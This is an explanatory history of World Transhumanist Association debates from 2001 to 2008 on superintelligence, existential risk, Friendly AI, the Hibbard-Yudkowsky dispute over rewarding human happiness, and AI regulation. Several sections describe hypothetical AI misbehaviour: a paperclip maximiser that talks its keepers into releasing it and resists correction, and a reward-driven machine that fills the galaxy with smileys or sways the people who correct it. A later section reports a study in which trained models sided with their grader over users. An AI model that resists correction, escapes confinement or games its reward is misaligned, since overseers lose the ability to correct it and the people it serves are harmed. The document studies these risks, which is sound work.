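# Friendly AI and superintelligence debates in the World Transhumanist Association, 2001 to 2008

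## The association, its mailing list and its published position on superintelligence

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) was a membership organisation for people who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded it in 1998, and it took the name Humanity+ in 2008. Its official definition of transhumanism put ageing and human abilities first, but many members also expected machines to surpass human intelligence within a few decades. Between 2001 and 2008 they argued over whether that would happen, whether there were sound grounds for predicting it, what such a machine should value, and whether governments should regulate its development.

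In these arguments, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence arrives and the future becomes hard to predict, though writers used the word in several senses. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to humans even after it becomes far more intelligent than they are.

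### Founders, venues and people

Before the WTA, transhumanists had the Extropy Institute. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and the institute in 1992, and many people first met transhumanist ideas on the institute's mailing list. The Extropians had a clear libertarian streak. More's principles included "spontaneous order", which he later replaced with "open society". According to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the WTA's founders wanted the association to include transhumanists from across the political spectrum and to be academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. Bostrom was one of those founders, so his account of the neighbouring group may not be impartial. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, a later edition of the association's FAQ, credits the Extropy Institute as a source for the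 first version.

The WTA began very small. In *WTA mailing list*, Bostrom (1998) announced a first list for "associates" willing to do practical work. Three years later, in *WTA Update (27 February 2001)*, Bostrom and Pearce (2001) were still looking for one or two volunteers who could spare an hour or two a week. This changed after Bostrom met the Toronto philosopher Mark Walker and James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, in 2001. Hughes became Secretary, the WTA adopted a constitution, and by 2005 Bostrom counted about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

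Members could argue on the public discussion list wta-talk, at the yearly TransVision conference, and in the WTA's online journal, which began as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and became the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The WTA also published a long *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom (2003) wrote with contributions from nearly a hundred people.

Bostrom taught at Yale in 2001 and had moved to Oxford by 2003, when he was the WTA's chair. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2000. The institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), described him as a Research Fellow working on the theory of Friendly AI and carried an appeal for donors to match $10,000 towards his "subsistence salary". The two organisations were on good terms, and the WTA's *WTA NEWS September 22, 2002* (2002) carried the institute's news under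 "Affiliates and Friends". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, became Yudkowsky's main opponent on how to design a safe machine.

### What survives of the list

A search turns up no pages from wta-talk's own archive, but it does find copies of newsletters and conference notices that WTA officers also sent to the Extropians' list, whose messages survive on other people's websites. Participants in some later disputes also kept and republished texts themselves.

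Copies of this kind are an unrepresentative sample of the list. People cross-post messages they think a second audience should see, so announcements and prepared arguments survive better than short replies. A participant who republishes an exchange also chooses where it starts and stops. This material doesn't show how many wta-talk readers took either side, or how often AI came up there compared with topics such as cloning. The WTA's published texts are much more reliable evidence.

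### Bostrom on existential risk

In 2002 the WTA's journal published Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks*, and much of its terminology for catastrophes went into the association's FAQ. *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, a disaster that people survive still counts if they permanently lose most of their potential.

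Bostrom sorted these disasters into four classes. A bang is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity, his word for a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably evolves away from the things we value.

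Bostrom classed badly programmed superintelligence as a "bang" and placed it fourth in a list of eleven, which he ranked roughly and tentatively by probability. Above it were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom, some able to copy themselves), nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. In his example, we tell a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The programmers' mistake was to turn a subgoal into a supergoal. Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* for more on this.

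Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the shrieks. A flawed machine might take over and pursue its faulty goals, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its own values on everyone else. He thought the conventional war between humans and roughly human-level robots shown in films was extremely improbable. He also listed superintelligence among the remedies. Avoiding a whimper may require a single agent at the highest level of organisation, a "singleton", to stop competition from eliminating things that people value but that give no competitive advantage. He wrote that a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence could fill that role.

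In Bostrom's "subjective opinion", it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no separate figure for superintelligence or any other single risk. In the FAQ a year later, he put the minimum at 20%. He did not explain the change, but the two figures cover slightly different things. The 25% figure covers all four classes of existential risk, while the 20% figure covers disasters that strike before people get the chance to become posthuman, which would leave out at least the whimpers.

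The paper ends with a rule that Bostrom named Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

1. An existential disaster is permanent. Its cost falls on all later generations, so unless one discounts the future heavily it is far worse than any disaster people could recover from.
2. The combined probability of such disasters is substantial. Even 1% would deserve serious attention with this much at stake.
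3. What people do now can change the probability, for example by speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.
4. Trial and error is useless here, because nobody gets to learn from the error. Markets will not fill the gap either, since everyone benefits from lower risk whether or not they paid for it.
5. So anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should treat the reduction of existential risk as a dominant aim.

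Bostrom called this a rule of thumb and granted that there are other moral objectives, but step 5 does not follow from the first four steps alone. If an okay outcome has probability *p* and value *V*, and disaster has value zero, the expected value of the future is *p* × *V*. At *p* = 0.75, raising *p* by one percentage point adds 0.01*V*, while making every okay future 1.4% better adds slightly more, 0.0105*V*. Both gains are proportional to *V*, so its enormous size does not affect which is larger.

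The rule therefore also holds only if okay futures are fairly similar in value, or if people today have little influence over which one they get. The definition partly meets the first condition, because a future that falls drastically short already counts as a disaster. In the FAQ, Bostrom came close to stating the missing premise that, with benefits this abundant, getting them at all matters more than getting them in their best form.

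Bostrom argued that maximin, the decision-theory rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, does not work for existential risk. No action removes that risk entirely, since a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy could reach Earth at any moment. The worst case of every action is therefore extinction, and following maximin would mean choosing whatever is most enjoyable if extinction is coming anyway.

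What counts as "okay" is much less settled. If a desirable future has to include many of the people alive today, then even a smooth, safe transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, a "shriek", because almost all of them would be dead. Bostrom recognized this problem but declined to resolve it. Whether Maxipok favors patience or hurry in developing AI depends on the answer. In the FAQ, Bostrom gave a reason to hurry when he wrote that, at 150,000 deaths a day, a week's delay in life extension means a million deaths.

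### The answers in the FAQ

Version 2.1 of the FAQ, from October 2003, is the closest thing the WTA had to an agreed position. Bostrom said it aimed for a broadly based consensus, and he thanked Yudkowsky for editorial help with the entire document.

Bostrom distinguished between weak and strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human mind running faster, for instance after being copied onto a fast computer. Strong superintelligence is smarter in kind, just as a human intellect differs from a dog's in ways that speeding up the dog's brain would not change.

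Bostrom split the question of when superintelligence might arrive into hardware and software. Estimates of the brain's processing power ranged from 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out from the retina, to 10¹⁷ or more. The higher number comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 10 instructions per signal. IBM expected its Blue Gene/L computer to reach about 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2005. Reaching 10¹⁷ would then require a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings, which would take about thirteen years at eighteen months each. Bostrom concluded that human-equivalent hardware was probably not much more than a couple of decades away, and his figures comfortably support this.

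He gave no date for the software, but reported that the vast majority of transhumanists expected superintelligence within a hundred years, and many expected it well within the first third of the century. He cited no poll for either claim.

Bostrom described the Singularity as a conjecture that technological progress will become so fast that the world changes almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. The likeliest cause would be a feedback loop in which smart systems design smarter ones. He traced this idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and the writer Vernor Vinge in 1993. Some people add that nothing after the Singularity is predictable, but Bostrom pointed out that this is a separate claim and needs its own argument, because a change can be abrupt without being unforeseeable. He wrote that transhumanists differ widely in how probable they think Vinge's scenario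 is.

Bostrom was mostly reassuring about whether enhanced humans would threaten people who stay as they are. He argued that laws already protect people of very unequal abilities from one another, and that the tallest 90% of the population could gang up on the shortest 10% but do not. He did not extend this reassurance to a single being that could take over the planet. He wanted such a superintelligence to have friendliness to humans as its top goal. He added that its builders "should be required to make a strong case" that launching it is safer than the alternatives, but did not say who would require this of them.

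The question about bans was a response to Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 had called for an end to research into robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Bostrom collected the usual replies, which were that a worldwide ban is unrealistic and would give up huge benefits, and that the poorest people may accept more risk than the rich in return for a better life. Another was that a ban could even increase the danger, by delaying defences and weakening those who comply relative to those who cheat.

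Bostrom's alternative was "differential technological development", which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He thought AI would pose a serious risk only once it approached human ability, and that people should then promote friendly systems and prevent unfriendly ones. In a harsher passage of his 2002 paper, which does not appear in the FAQ's answer, he argued that states might have to use pre-emptive force against a country that developed self-copying nanomachines without adequate regulation.

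### A machine that wants paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The paper appeared in a volume published by an institute for systems research and cybernetics, not by the WTA.

The first step is that intelligence does not determine motives, so a brilliant machine can have an arbitrary goal. The first superintelligence would probably be very powerful, perhaps without any rival, and locking it in an isolated computer might fail because it could talk its keepers into letting it out. It would also keep its original goal, since adopting a different one would make the original less likely to be achieved. A machine built to make paperclips would therefore convert first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and resist anyone who tried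 to correct it, even if it had no hatred of humans. Its goal is trivial from the start, whereas the 2002 example involved a sensible request that went wrong.

Bostrom used the same reasoning to offer reassurance that a friendly machine will not deliberately become unfriendly, just as a true friend does not want to become someone who would hurt you. The argument has limits, some of which he stated. It applies to a machine with a clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have, and it rules out only deliberate change. It also doesn't help programmers who specify the wrong goal. For that problem, he suggested asking the machine to work out how we would judge the possible outcomes if we had thought for a very long time with better minds. This idea is close to the "collective volition" that Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

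Bostrom argued against delay. He concluded that the risk seems lowest if we build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If superintelligence is feasible, he reasoned, someone will probably build it eventually, so we can't avoid the risk. He thought it better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, because it could protect us from nanotechnology, which would do little to protect us from a superintelligence.

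The argument is that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, and it supports haste only if nanotechnology is close. It did look close to Bostrom, who repeated in the FAQ a common guess that the first general-purpose nanotechnological assembler would arrive around 2018, give or take a decade. But the argument gives no way to weigh an extra year of care against an extra year of exposure to nanotechnology, and "great care" can easily conflict with "as soon as possible".

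### Friendly AI at TransVision

It is harder to show that these ideas were discussed at the WTA's conferences. In *Existential Risks*, a message to the Extropians' list, Bostrom (2001) announced that he would give his paper at TransVision in Berlin. If he did, the audience may well have heard about badly programmed superintelligence, but the announcement does not establish that he gave it.

The 2003 conference at Yale is better documented. The World Transhumanist Association's *Transvision conf* notice lists its theme as the human body and bioethics, although one of the co-sponsoring Yale groups studied AI. The Center for Genetics and Society counted about 130 attendees. Reason magazine's report, *Making the Future Safe*, opens with a talk from a session on reproductive technology.

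In April, Hughes (2003) posted a list of the planned talks, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*. None of the first nineteen entries is about Friendly AI. The closest is a talk by David Calverley, a lawyer, on AI as a legal entity. Bostrom's own talk was on human and posthuman dignity. The list continues beyond those nineteen, so they don't settle whether anyone spoke about Friendly AI at Yale. By that October, Friendly AI had reached members in print through the FAQ, whose answer on threats to unaugmented humans cites only Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

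## Hibbard and Yudkowsky on teaching a machine to value human happiness

Hibbard's plan, published in 2001, the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*, was much simpler than the one in that work. He wanted human happiness to be the machine's reward. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in June 2006 in a series of emails that they copied to wta-talk.

### Happiness as the reward

Hibbard set out the plan in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for *Computer Graphics*. He thought intelligent machines would arrive within about a hundred years, and that rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics would not control them. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to shape the machine's values through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to favour behaviour that earns reward.

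1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result into a much more intelligent machine as its basic values. Happy people then give it positive reinforcement, and unhappy people negative.
3. The machine also learns to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions become part of its values.

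Hibbard foresaw some of the problems. A machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die, so his model was a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own, and thought the public would support laws requiring such values.

In his 2004 symposium paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard changed the second step so that the machine never stops learning to recognise humans and their happiness. One set of processes learns this recognition, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. Another set learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first set recognises it. Hibbard thought this safer because machine intelligence would change the world, and a fixed recogniser would become outdated. He gave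 long-term happiness a heavy weight so that the machine would not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure. He also suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people would never increase the machine's reward.

### From *Creating Friendly AI* to collective volition

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wanted a machine that could cope with its programmers' mistakes, ideally even if all of them were wrong about what was friendly. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. If programmers from one party made "drive on the right" the goal, the machine would be stuck with their guess, but if they made the goal fewer accidents, it could check which side was safer.

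The goal architecture applies this idea to friendliness as a whole. Friendliness is the top goal, and the machine values anything else only as a means to it. The machine treats its description of friendliness as provisional and what the programmers tell it as evidence about the goal, because they may have described it badly. It also examines how it came to have its goals, so that it can recognize a programmer's mistake and fix it.

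Yudkowsky later abandoned this design. In an email of 12 June 2006, he wrote that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard probability theory (Yudkowsky 2006). He did not list the flaws. His closest explanation is a 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he recalled looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that they would have been disastrous. Even in 2001, when he already knew about the problem of Friendly AI, he had not really believed that he could fail. After the 2002 realisation, he would not proceed until he knew it was safe. He did not mention *Creating Friendly AI* in the post, so the connection is an inference, but the dates fit, and a collection of plausible safeguards would not have given him that knowledge.

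In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the problem into three tasks for programmers: keeping a machine's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a framework for the goal that doesn't wipe out humanity. He considered the third the hardest, and his proposal, collective volition, addresses only the second.

He explained it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but doesn't help him, and what he would have chosen with the right information is his "volition". Yudkowsky wanted the first Friendly AI to work this out for all of humanity:

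1. It predicts what each person would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. It includes the effect of growing up further together, since people change one another's minds.
2. It looks for wishes that agree. This is not a majority vote, and a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%.
3. It acts where the agreement is strong, and needs less agreement to prevent something than to push humanity towards a specific future.
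4. If the predictions are too chaotic, it does not guess. It leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down.

Hibbard's machine would go by the happiness people express, while Yudkowsky's would go by what they would want after a great deal of learning and thought. But Yudkowsky said very little about how the machine would predict this, and described the process as "something complicated". He also admitted that one could call a program a volition-extrapolator even if it replaced a person with a potted plant and read the waving of the leaves, so the name guarantees nothing. Programmers would still have to get the intended idea into the machine, which is the same gap he would find in Hibbard's proposal.

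### Tanks and smiley faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky posted a draft chapter on AI and global risk and asked readers to point out gross mistakes. The chapter was for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failure, where programmers build the wrong thing, from technical failure, where their code does not do what they expected. His example of the first was hard-wiring a machine to bring about communism. For the second he quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and then told a story about tanks.

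The US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers have 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it classifies all the rest correctly. The Pentagon tries it on new photos and finds it no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank photos on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

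The story is probably an urban legend, and Yudkowsky noted in print that he could find no first-hand report of it. But it describes a real failure, in which a test misses a mistake because the test data contain the same one.

Yudkowsky then imagined a network that learns to recognise smiling people but might also put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If that network supplied the values of a superintelligence, the machine could earn far more reward by filling the galaxy with microscopic smileys than by making anyone happy. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work perfectly. He had used almost the same example in 2004, but without naming Hibbard and with smileys filling only the solar system.

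### Three complaints

The emails share the subject line *Re: Two draft papers*. Both men posted to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, and sent copies to wta-talk, to the Extropians' list and to a list on general AI. Hibbard kept the emails, including Yudkowsky's replies, on his university website.

On 5 June Hibbard (2006) made three complaints. He said he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's, so Yudkowsky was explaining the failure of someone else's idea. He argued that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that tiny smileys would certainly not fool it. He also said he had replaced his own idea in 2004, so Yudkowsky should criticise the new version.

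Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day. He wrote that the tank story illustrates a general problem with learning from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not shown any method that avoids it. On the second complaint, he argued that a machine does not review its code and reject it if the programmers meant something else, because the machine is the code. Early on, he argued, the machine cannot make smileys, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can, the programmers' frowns count for very little compared with a galaxy of smileys. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version, but he offered a footnote with a link to any reply Hibbard wrote.

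Yudkowsky also said he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and he had looked for a quotation in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". This justification is weaker than it sounds, because *Computer Graphics* was not an AI journal and Hibbard had introduced his piece as a column.

On 7 June Hibbard (2006) withdrew his hard-wiring proposal and asked Yudkowsky whether he thought reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or could produce intelligence but must fail to make it friendly. If Yudkowsky thought the second, Hibbard said he should attack a strong version of the idea, and listed six conditions it would have to meet. For example, the machine would have to recognise emotions as well as any human and understand what makes each person happy in the long term.

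Two of Hibbard's six conditions conflict. He wanted to count the dead as maximally unhappy, and to combine people's happiness, perhaps by averaging, in a way that gives the machine no reason simply to increase the number of people. Suppose ten living people score +1 each and ten dead people score −1 each, so the average is zero. Adding ten more happy people raises it to one third. As long as the dead are included in the average, the machine has a reason to create more people. Yudkowsky did not discuss such details, and called the list "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

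### One set of labels, two rules

His reply of 12 June contains the clearest argument in the exchange. Yudkowsky supposed that a machine learns from fifteen labelled examples, of which three are human smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". It grows into a superintelligence and meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smileys. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

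| Rule | 3 training smiles | 12 other training examples | 2 new human smiles | 3 new smileys | 13 other new things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | plus | minus | plus | minus | minus |
| Anything smile-shaped | plus | minus | plus | plus | minus |

The two rules differ only on the smileys. Both fit all fifteen training labels, and the new data come without labels, so the machine can't tell from the data which rule the programmers meant. Its choice depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to choose one rule over others that fit equally well.

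Hibbard had said that any good recogniser could tell a smiley from a person. Yudkowsky agreed, but argued that telling two images apart is a different task from classifying them as people would wish. A computer can tell images apart by checking whether their pixels are the same, but to classify them it needs to know what people wanted, and the images don't contain that information. If the army had wanted a weather detector, a network that learned to spot tanks would have seemed just as wrong.

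In August 2008 Yudkowsky quantified this in *Magical Categories*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. In a simpler example with three pixels, there are 8 possible images and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them. Labelling an image with its group halves the number of sortings that still fit, so 2³ = 8 remain after five labels, and only labelling all eight images would leave one.

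This shows that examples alone never determine the rule, but it doesn't show that a machine will pick a bad one. The same calculation applies to a child learning the word "dog", and children mostly end up agreeing with everyone else. The danger of Hibbard's plan depends on how closely a machine's bias in choosing among rules would match a human's, and neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky offered evidence about that.

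### Could so clever a machine be so stupid?

Hibbard (2006) gave his best reply on 15 June. He called Yudkowsky's scenario inconsistent because it needs a machine that is intelligent enough to rule the world but cannot tell a smiley face from a human. He also argued that people agree very widely about what counts as human, so a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify as they do.

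The charge of inconsistency fails against the 2001 plan because the plan separates the intelligence from the recogniser. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness, engineers freeze the result, and a far more intelligent machine then pursues whatever the frozen part rewards. That machine could know that a smiley is not a person and still get its reward from smileys, much as a chemist can know everything about saccharin and still find it sweet. It would have no reason to repair the recogniser, since doing so would reduce its reward.

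In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard added that even simple networks can learn to distinguish smileys from human faces. They can if someone thinks to include smileys in the training data, but that doesn't help with cases nobody has thought of.

The argument from consensus works better, because in the 2004 version people can keep correcting the recogniser. They would tell it that smileys are not human, and it would learn. But the corrections come from whatever it currently recognises as human. If it wrongly classifies some objects as human, their apparent agreement helps train the next version, which can reinforce the mistake. The part of the machine that acts also receives more reward when the recogniser's standards are looser, which gives it an incentive to influence the people doing the correcting. Yudkowsky's own objection was that the machine might mass-produce tiny speakers chirping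 "Yes! Good job!".

Hibbard also weakened his case by defining reinforcement learning so broadly that it included evolution and the scientific method as well as human brains. He then reasoned that since reinforcement learning is enough for human intelligence, a superintelligence built on it would make classifications within the range of human consensus. Evolution, which he had included, is a counterexample because it has produced remarkable designs without being guided by human opinions about what is good.

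Yudkowsky did not prove his side either. Hibbard had asked for a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must go wrong, and Yudkowsky gave a good account of how it could. Showing that it could go wrong may be reason enough not to build a machine that nobody could correct afterwards, but it does not establish what Yudkowsky said on 6 June he was arguing, that Hibbard's proposal would destroy the world.

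### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Robin Lee Powell stated the disagreement most clearly, in an exchange posted only to SL4. Powell objected that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered on 8 June that the machine should go by long-term life satisfaction, and that most people would not see it in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on. Powell had explained why a machine would do this even if it understood as well as Powell did that people would not want it: "Because *I* care about what people say they want." Hibbard's machine, in Powell's view, would aim only to make them happy.

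When asked what the machine would value, Hibbard kept describing what it would be able to recognise. He had some reason to, because in his design the recogniser supplies the reward. Better recognition therefore means better values, as long as the recogniser that improves is the one supplying the reward. Yudkowsky treated the recogniser as fixed early in the machine's development, which was true of the plan he quoted but not of the one Hibbard was defending. Neither man said how to base the machine's reward on its best understanding of people, or how to keep it that way once the machine could interfere with both the reward and the understanding.

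Yudkowsky also ran two objections together. The first is that the machine could learn the wrong category, as with the smileys. The second, which he added in *Magical Categories*, is that a machine that learned exactly the right category of human smile could still be deadly, because it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and copy them. Recognizing smiles more accurately would not prevent this, because smiles are the wrong thing to reward. Hibbard's emphasis on life satisfaction, which takes in the whole way a person lives, was a partial answer.

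### The chapter in print

Yudkowsky included the footnote he had promised in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, reporting Hibbard's objection that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general and directing readers to both men's replies. He also summarised the two-layer design in one sentence, listed the 2004 paper among his references and thanked Hibbard for comments.

But the 2001 quotation stayed, along with the tanks and the smileys. On 12 June Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he planned to say the proposal had changed. In print he called the two-layer system "Hibbard's model" and did not mention that Hibbard had withdrawn the hard-wiring proposed in the passage he was attacking. He also wrote that Hibbard nowhere proposed an AI that does what people mean. That is a harsh reading of the 2004 version, in which people's agreement is supposed to keep the machine's idea of happiness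 close to theirs. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason".

### Reward-seeking in trained models

Researchers can now test part of this disagreement on real systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues looked for models that do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Such models are hard to identify when the grader and the user seem to want the same thing, so the researchers used synthetic documents to teach models that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers another. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and the later versions sided more with the grader. They also cited work from 2025 in which models learned what reward models prefer and acted on it. These results favour Yudkowsky on the main point, since a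 model can have information about what people want and still act on what it thinks earns reward. They are also a warning about Hibbard's 2004 design, which uses human agreement as a training signal. Hibbard was right that reinforcement can shape what a system pursues, and the o3 result gives no sign that the models were too stupid to understand what people wanted. The experiment did not test whether a model's idea of happiness would survive a change of circumstances as large as the one Yudkowsky imagined.

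## Whether governments should regulate the development of superintelligence

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about politics in 2003. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring the political process. He posted the critique to the SL4 and general AI mailing lists that May, under the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He did not send it to wta-talk, where he did not raise the subject until 2006.

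### Who chooses the values

Hibbard thought that a good design would achieve little unless somebody forced the owners of the machines to use it.

1. Individual researchers will make the breakthroughs, and many of them will want AI to serve everyone. But rich organisations will get hold of their ideas by reading, hiring or buying, and a government may simply seize them.
2. The most powerful machines will run on five-billion-dollar computers, which only those organisations can afford.
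3. The owners will choose the values. Corporations will want profit, and governments will want political and military power.
4. The institute's guidelines leave words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so an owner can define them to suit itself.
5. Only a strong public movement can get elected governments to make these organisations protect everybody's interests. It will need an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

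Hibbard compared regulating superintelligence with the rules that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. But governments are owners with bad motives in step 3 and enforcers in step 5. The public movement therefore has to be strong enough to control governments as well as companies, and he said little about how it would control a military project.

### The institute's objections

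Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in 2001, in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who he thought were also the most likely to make an AI friendly. He argued that a review board would help only if it was more competent than at least one leading project, and that it would impose its ideas on all the others as well. He thought politicians would choose whatever sounded safest, such as "unbreakable" Asimov-style laws.

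He also doubted that inspectors could check what mattered. They could confirm that a program contained a required feature, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves while writing it. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, under which a programmer who doesn't understand modularity will write code that only looks modular. He preferred informal pressure and "selective support", which means picking the technology you like and speeding it up.

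In his reply to Hibbard on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky added that the danger was a disaster caused by accident, since few people want to destroy the world. He said that people fighting over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He reasoned that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represent humanity, while anyone who didn't know how would get something they never asked for.

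This leaves out people who have the skill but are still selfish. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but he offered no evidence that skill and good character go together so reliably.

Hibbard answered the next day that government workers already judge whether nuclear plants are safe. The comparison is weak in one respect, because engineers understood reactors and nobody had a tested theory of safe AI. But a regulator who cannot tell whether a design is safe can still refuse to permit it, and Hibbard also pointed out that Americans had stopped building new nuclear plants because they doubted the plants' safety.

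### Time to react

Much of the quarrel depended on how long the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would last, as Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who read both lists, pointed out on 23 May. In a hard takeoff, one project has a radical insight and its machine rapidly improves itself. In a soft takeoff, people approach real AI gradually, which leaves room for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring the safeguards of a soft takeoff, while the institute's arguments mostly concerned a hard one.

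Yudkowsky had said something close to this. In his reply of 10 May he listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, including that AIs would arrive a bit at a time and improve at about the same rate. He was worried about machines that "go FOOM", and said he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if powerful organisations owned programs that could not rapidly improve themselves. He had been trying to influence Goertzel since at least October 2000, when he told the Extropians' list that he hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid takeoff was likelier, or to get him to design for one anyway. By 2003 Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

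Hibbard replied to Goertzel on 26 May that the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them. He thought no current research was making progress on connecting words to experience, such as connecting "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He added that even a very intelligent machine would then need a lot of experience before it could make fine judgements of value.

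Regulation also works only if officials can find the projects. Hibbard granted that somebody might hide the first intelligent machines, but probably not for long, since a wealthy and open society like the United States has many whistle-blowers. An outlaw project would have to conceal its large computers, expert staff and network access, while the government could pay for a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or larger. This argument depends on his assumption of a slow takeoff, because a leak after six months would come too late if the takeoff lasted only a week.

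He then set out three policies:

- **Prohibit AI.** Hibbard thought this technically impossible, because outlaws would build it anyway unless technological progress stopped worldwide. It was also politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth.
- **Leave it alone.** He attributed this view to the institute and to most members of SL4. He thought voters would not stand for it once machines began to surprise them, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.
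- **Regulate it.** This was what remained, "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives".

Hibbard gave no calculation for that probability, and ruling out two policies doesn't show that the third works. He admitted that regulation guaranteed nothing, and called the possibility that some countries would not regulate "a disturbing problem". He also thought regulating the research of 2003 would be counterproductive, and wanted to wait until a project achieved a breakthrough. That makes his plan even more dependent on a slow takeoff, because governments would have to pass the law, staff the agency and negotiate the treaties after the breakthrough.

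### One enforceable rule

On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that they believed would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said that no advocate had yet been able to do so.

In his reply on 29 May, Hibbard warned that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. He proposed that any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations per second be required to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵. Experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognises happiness. He allowed exemptions for harmless uses, with courts to settle disputes.

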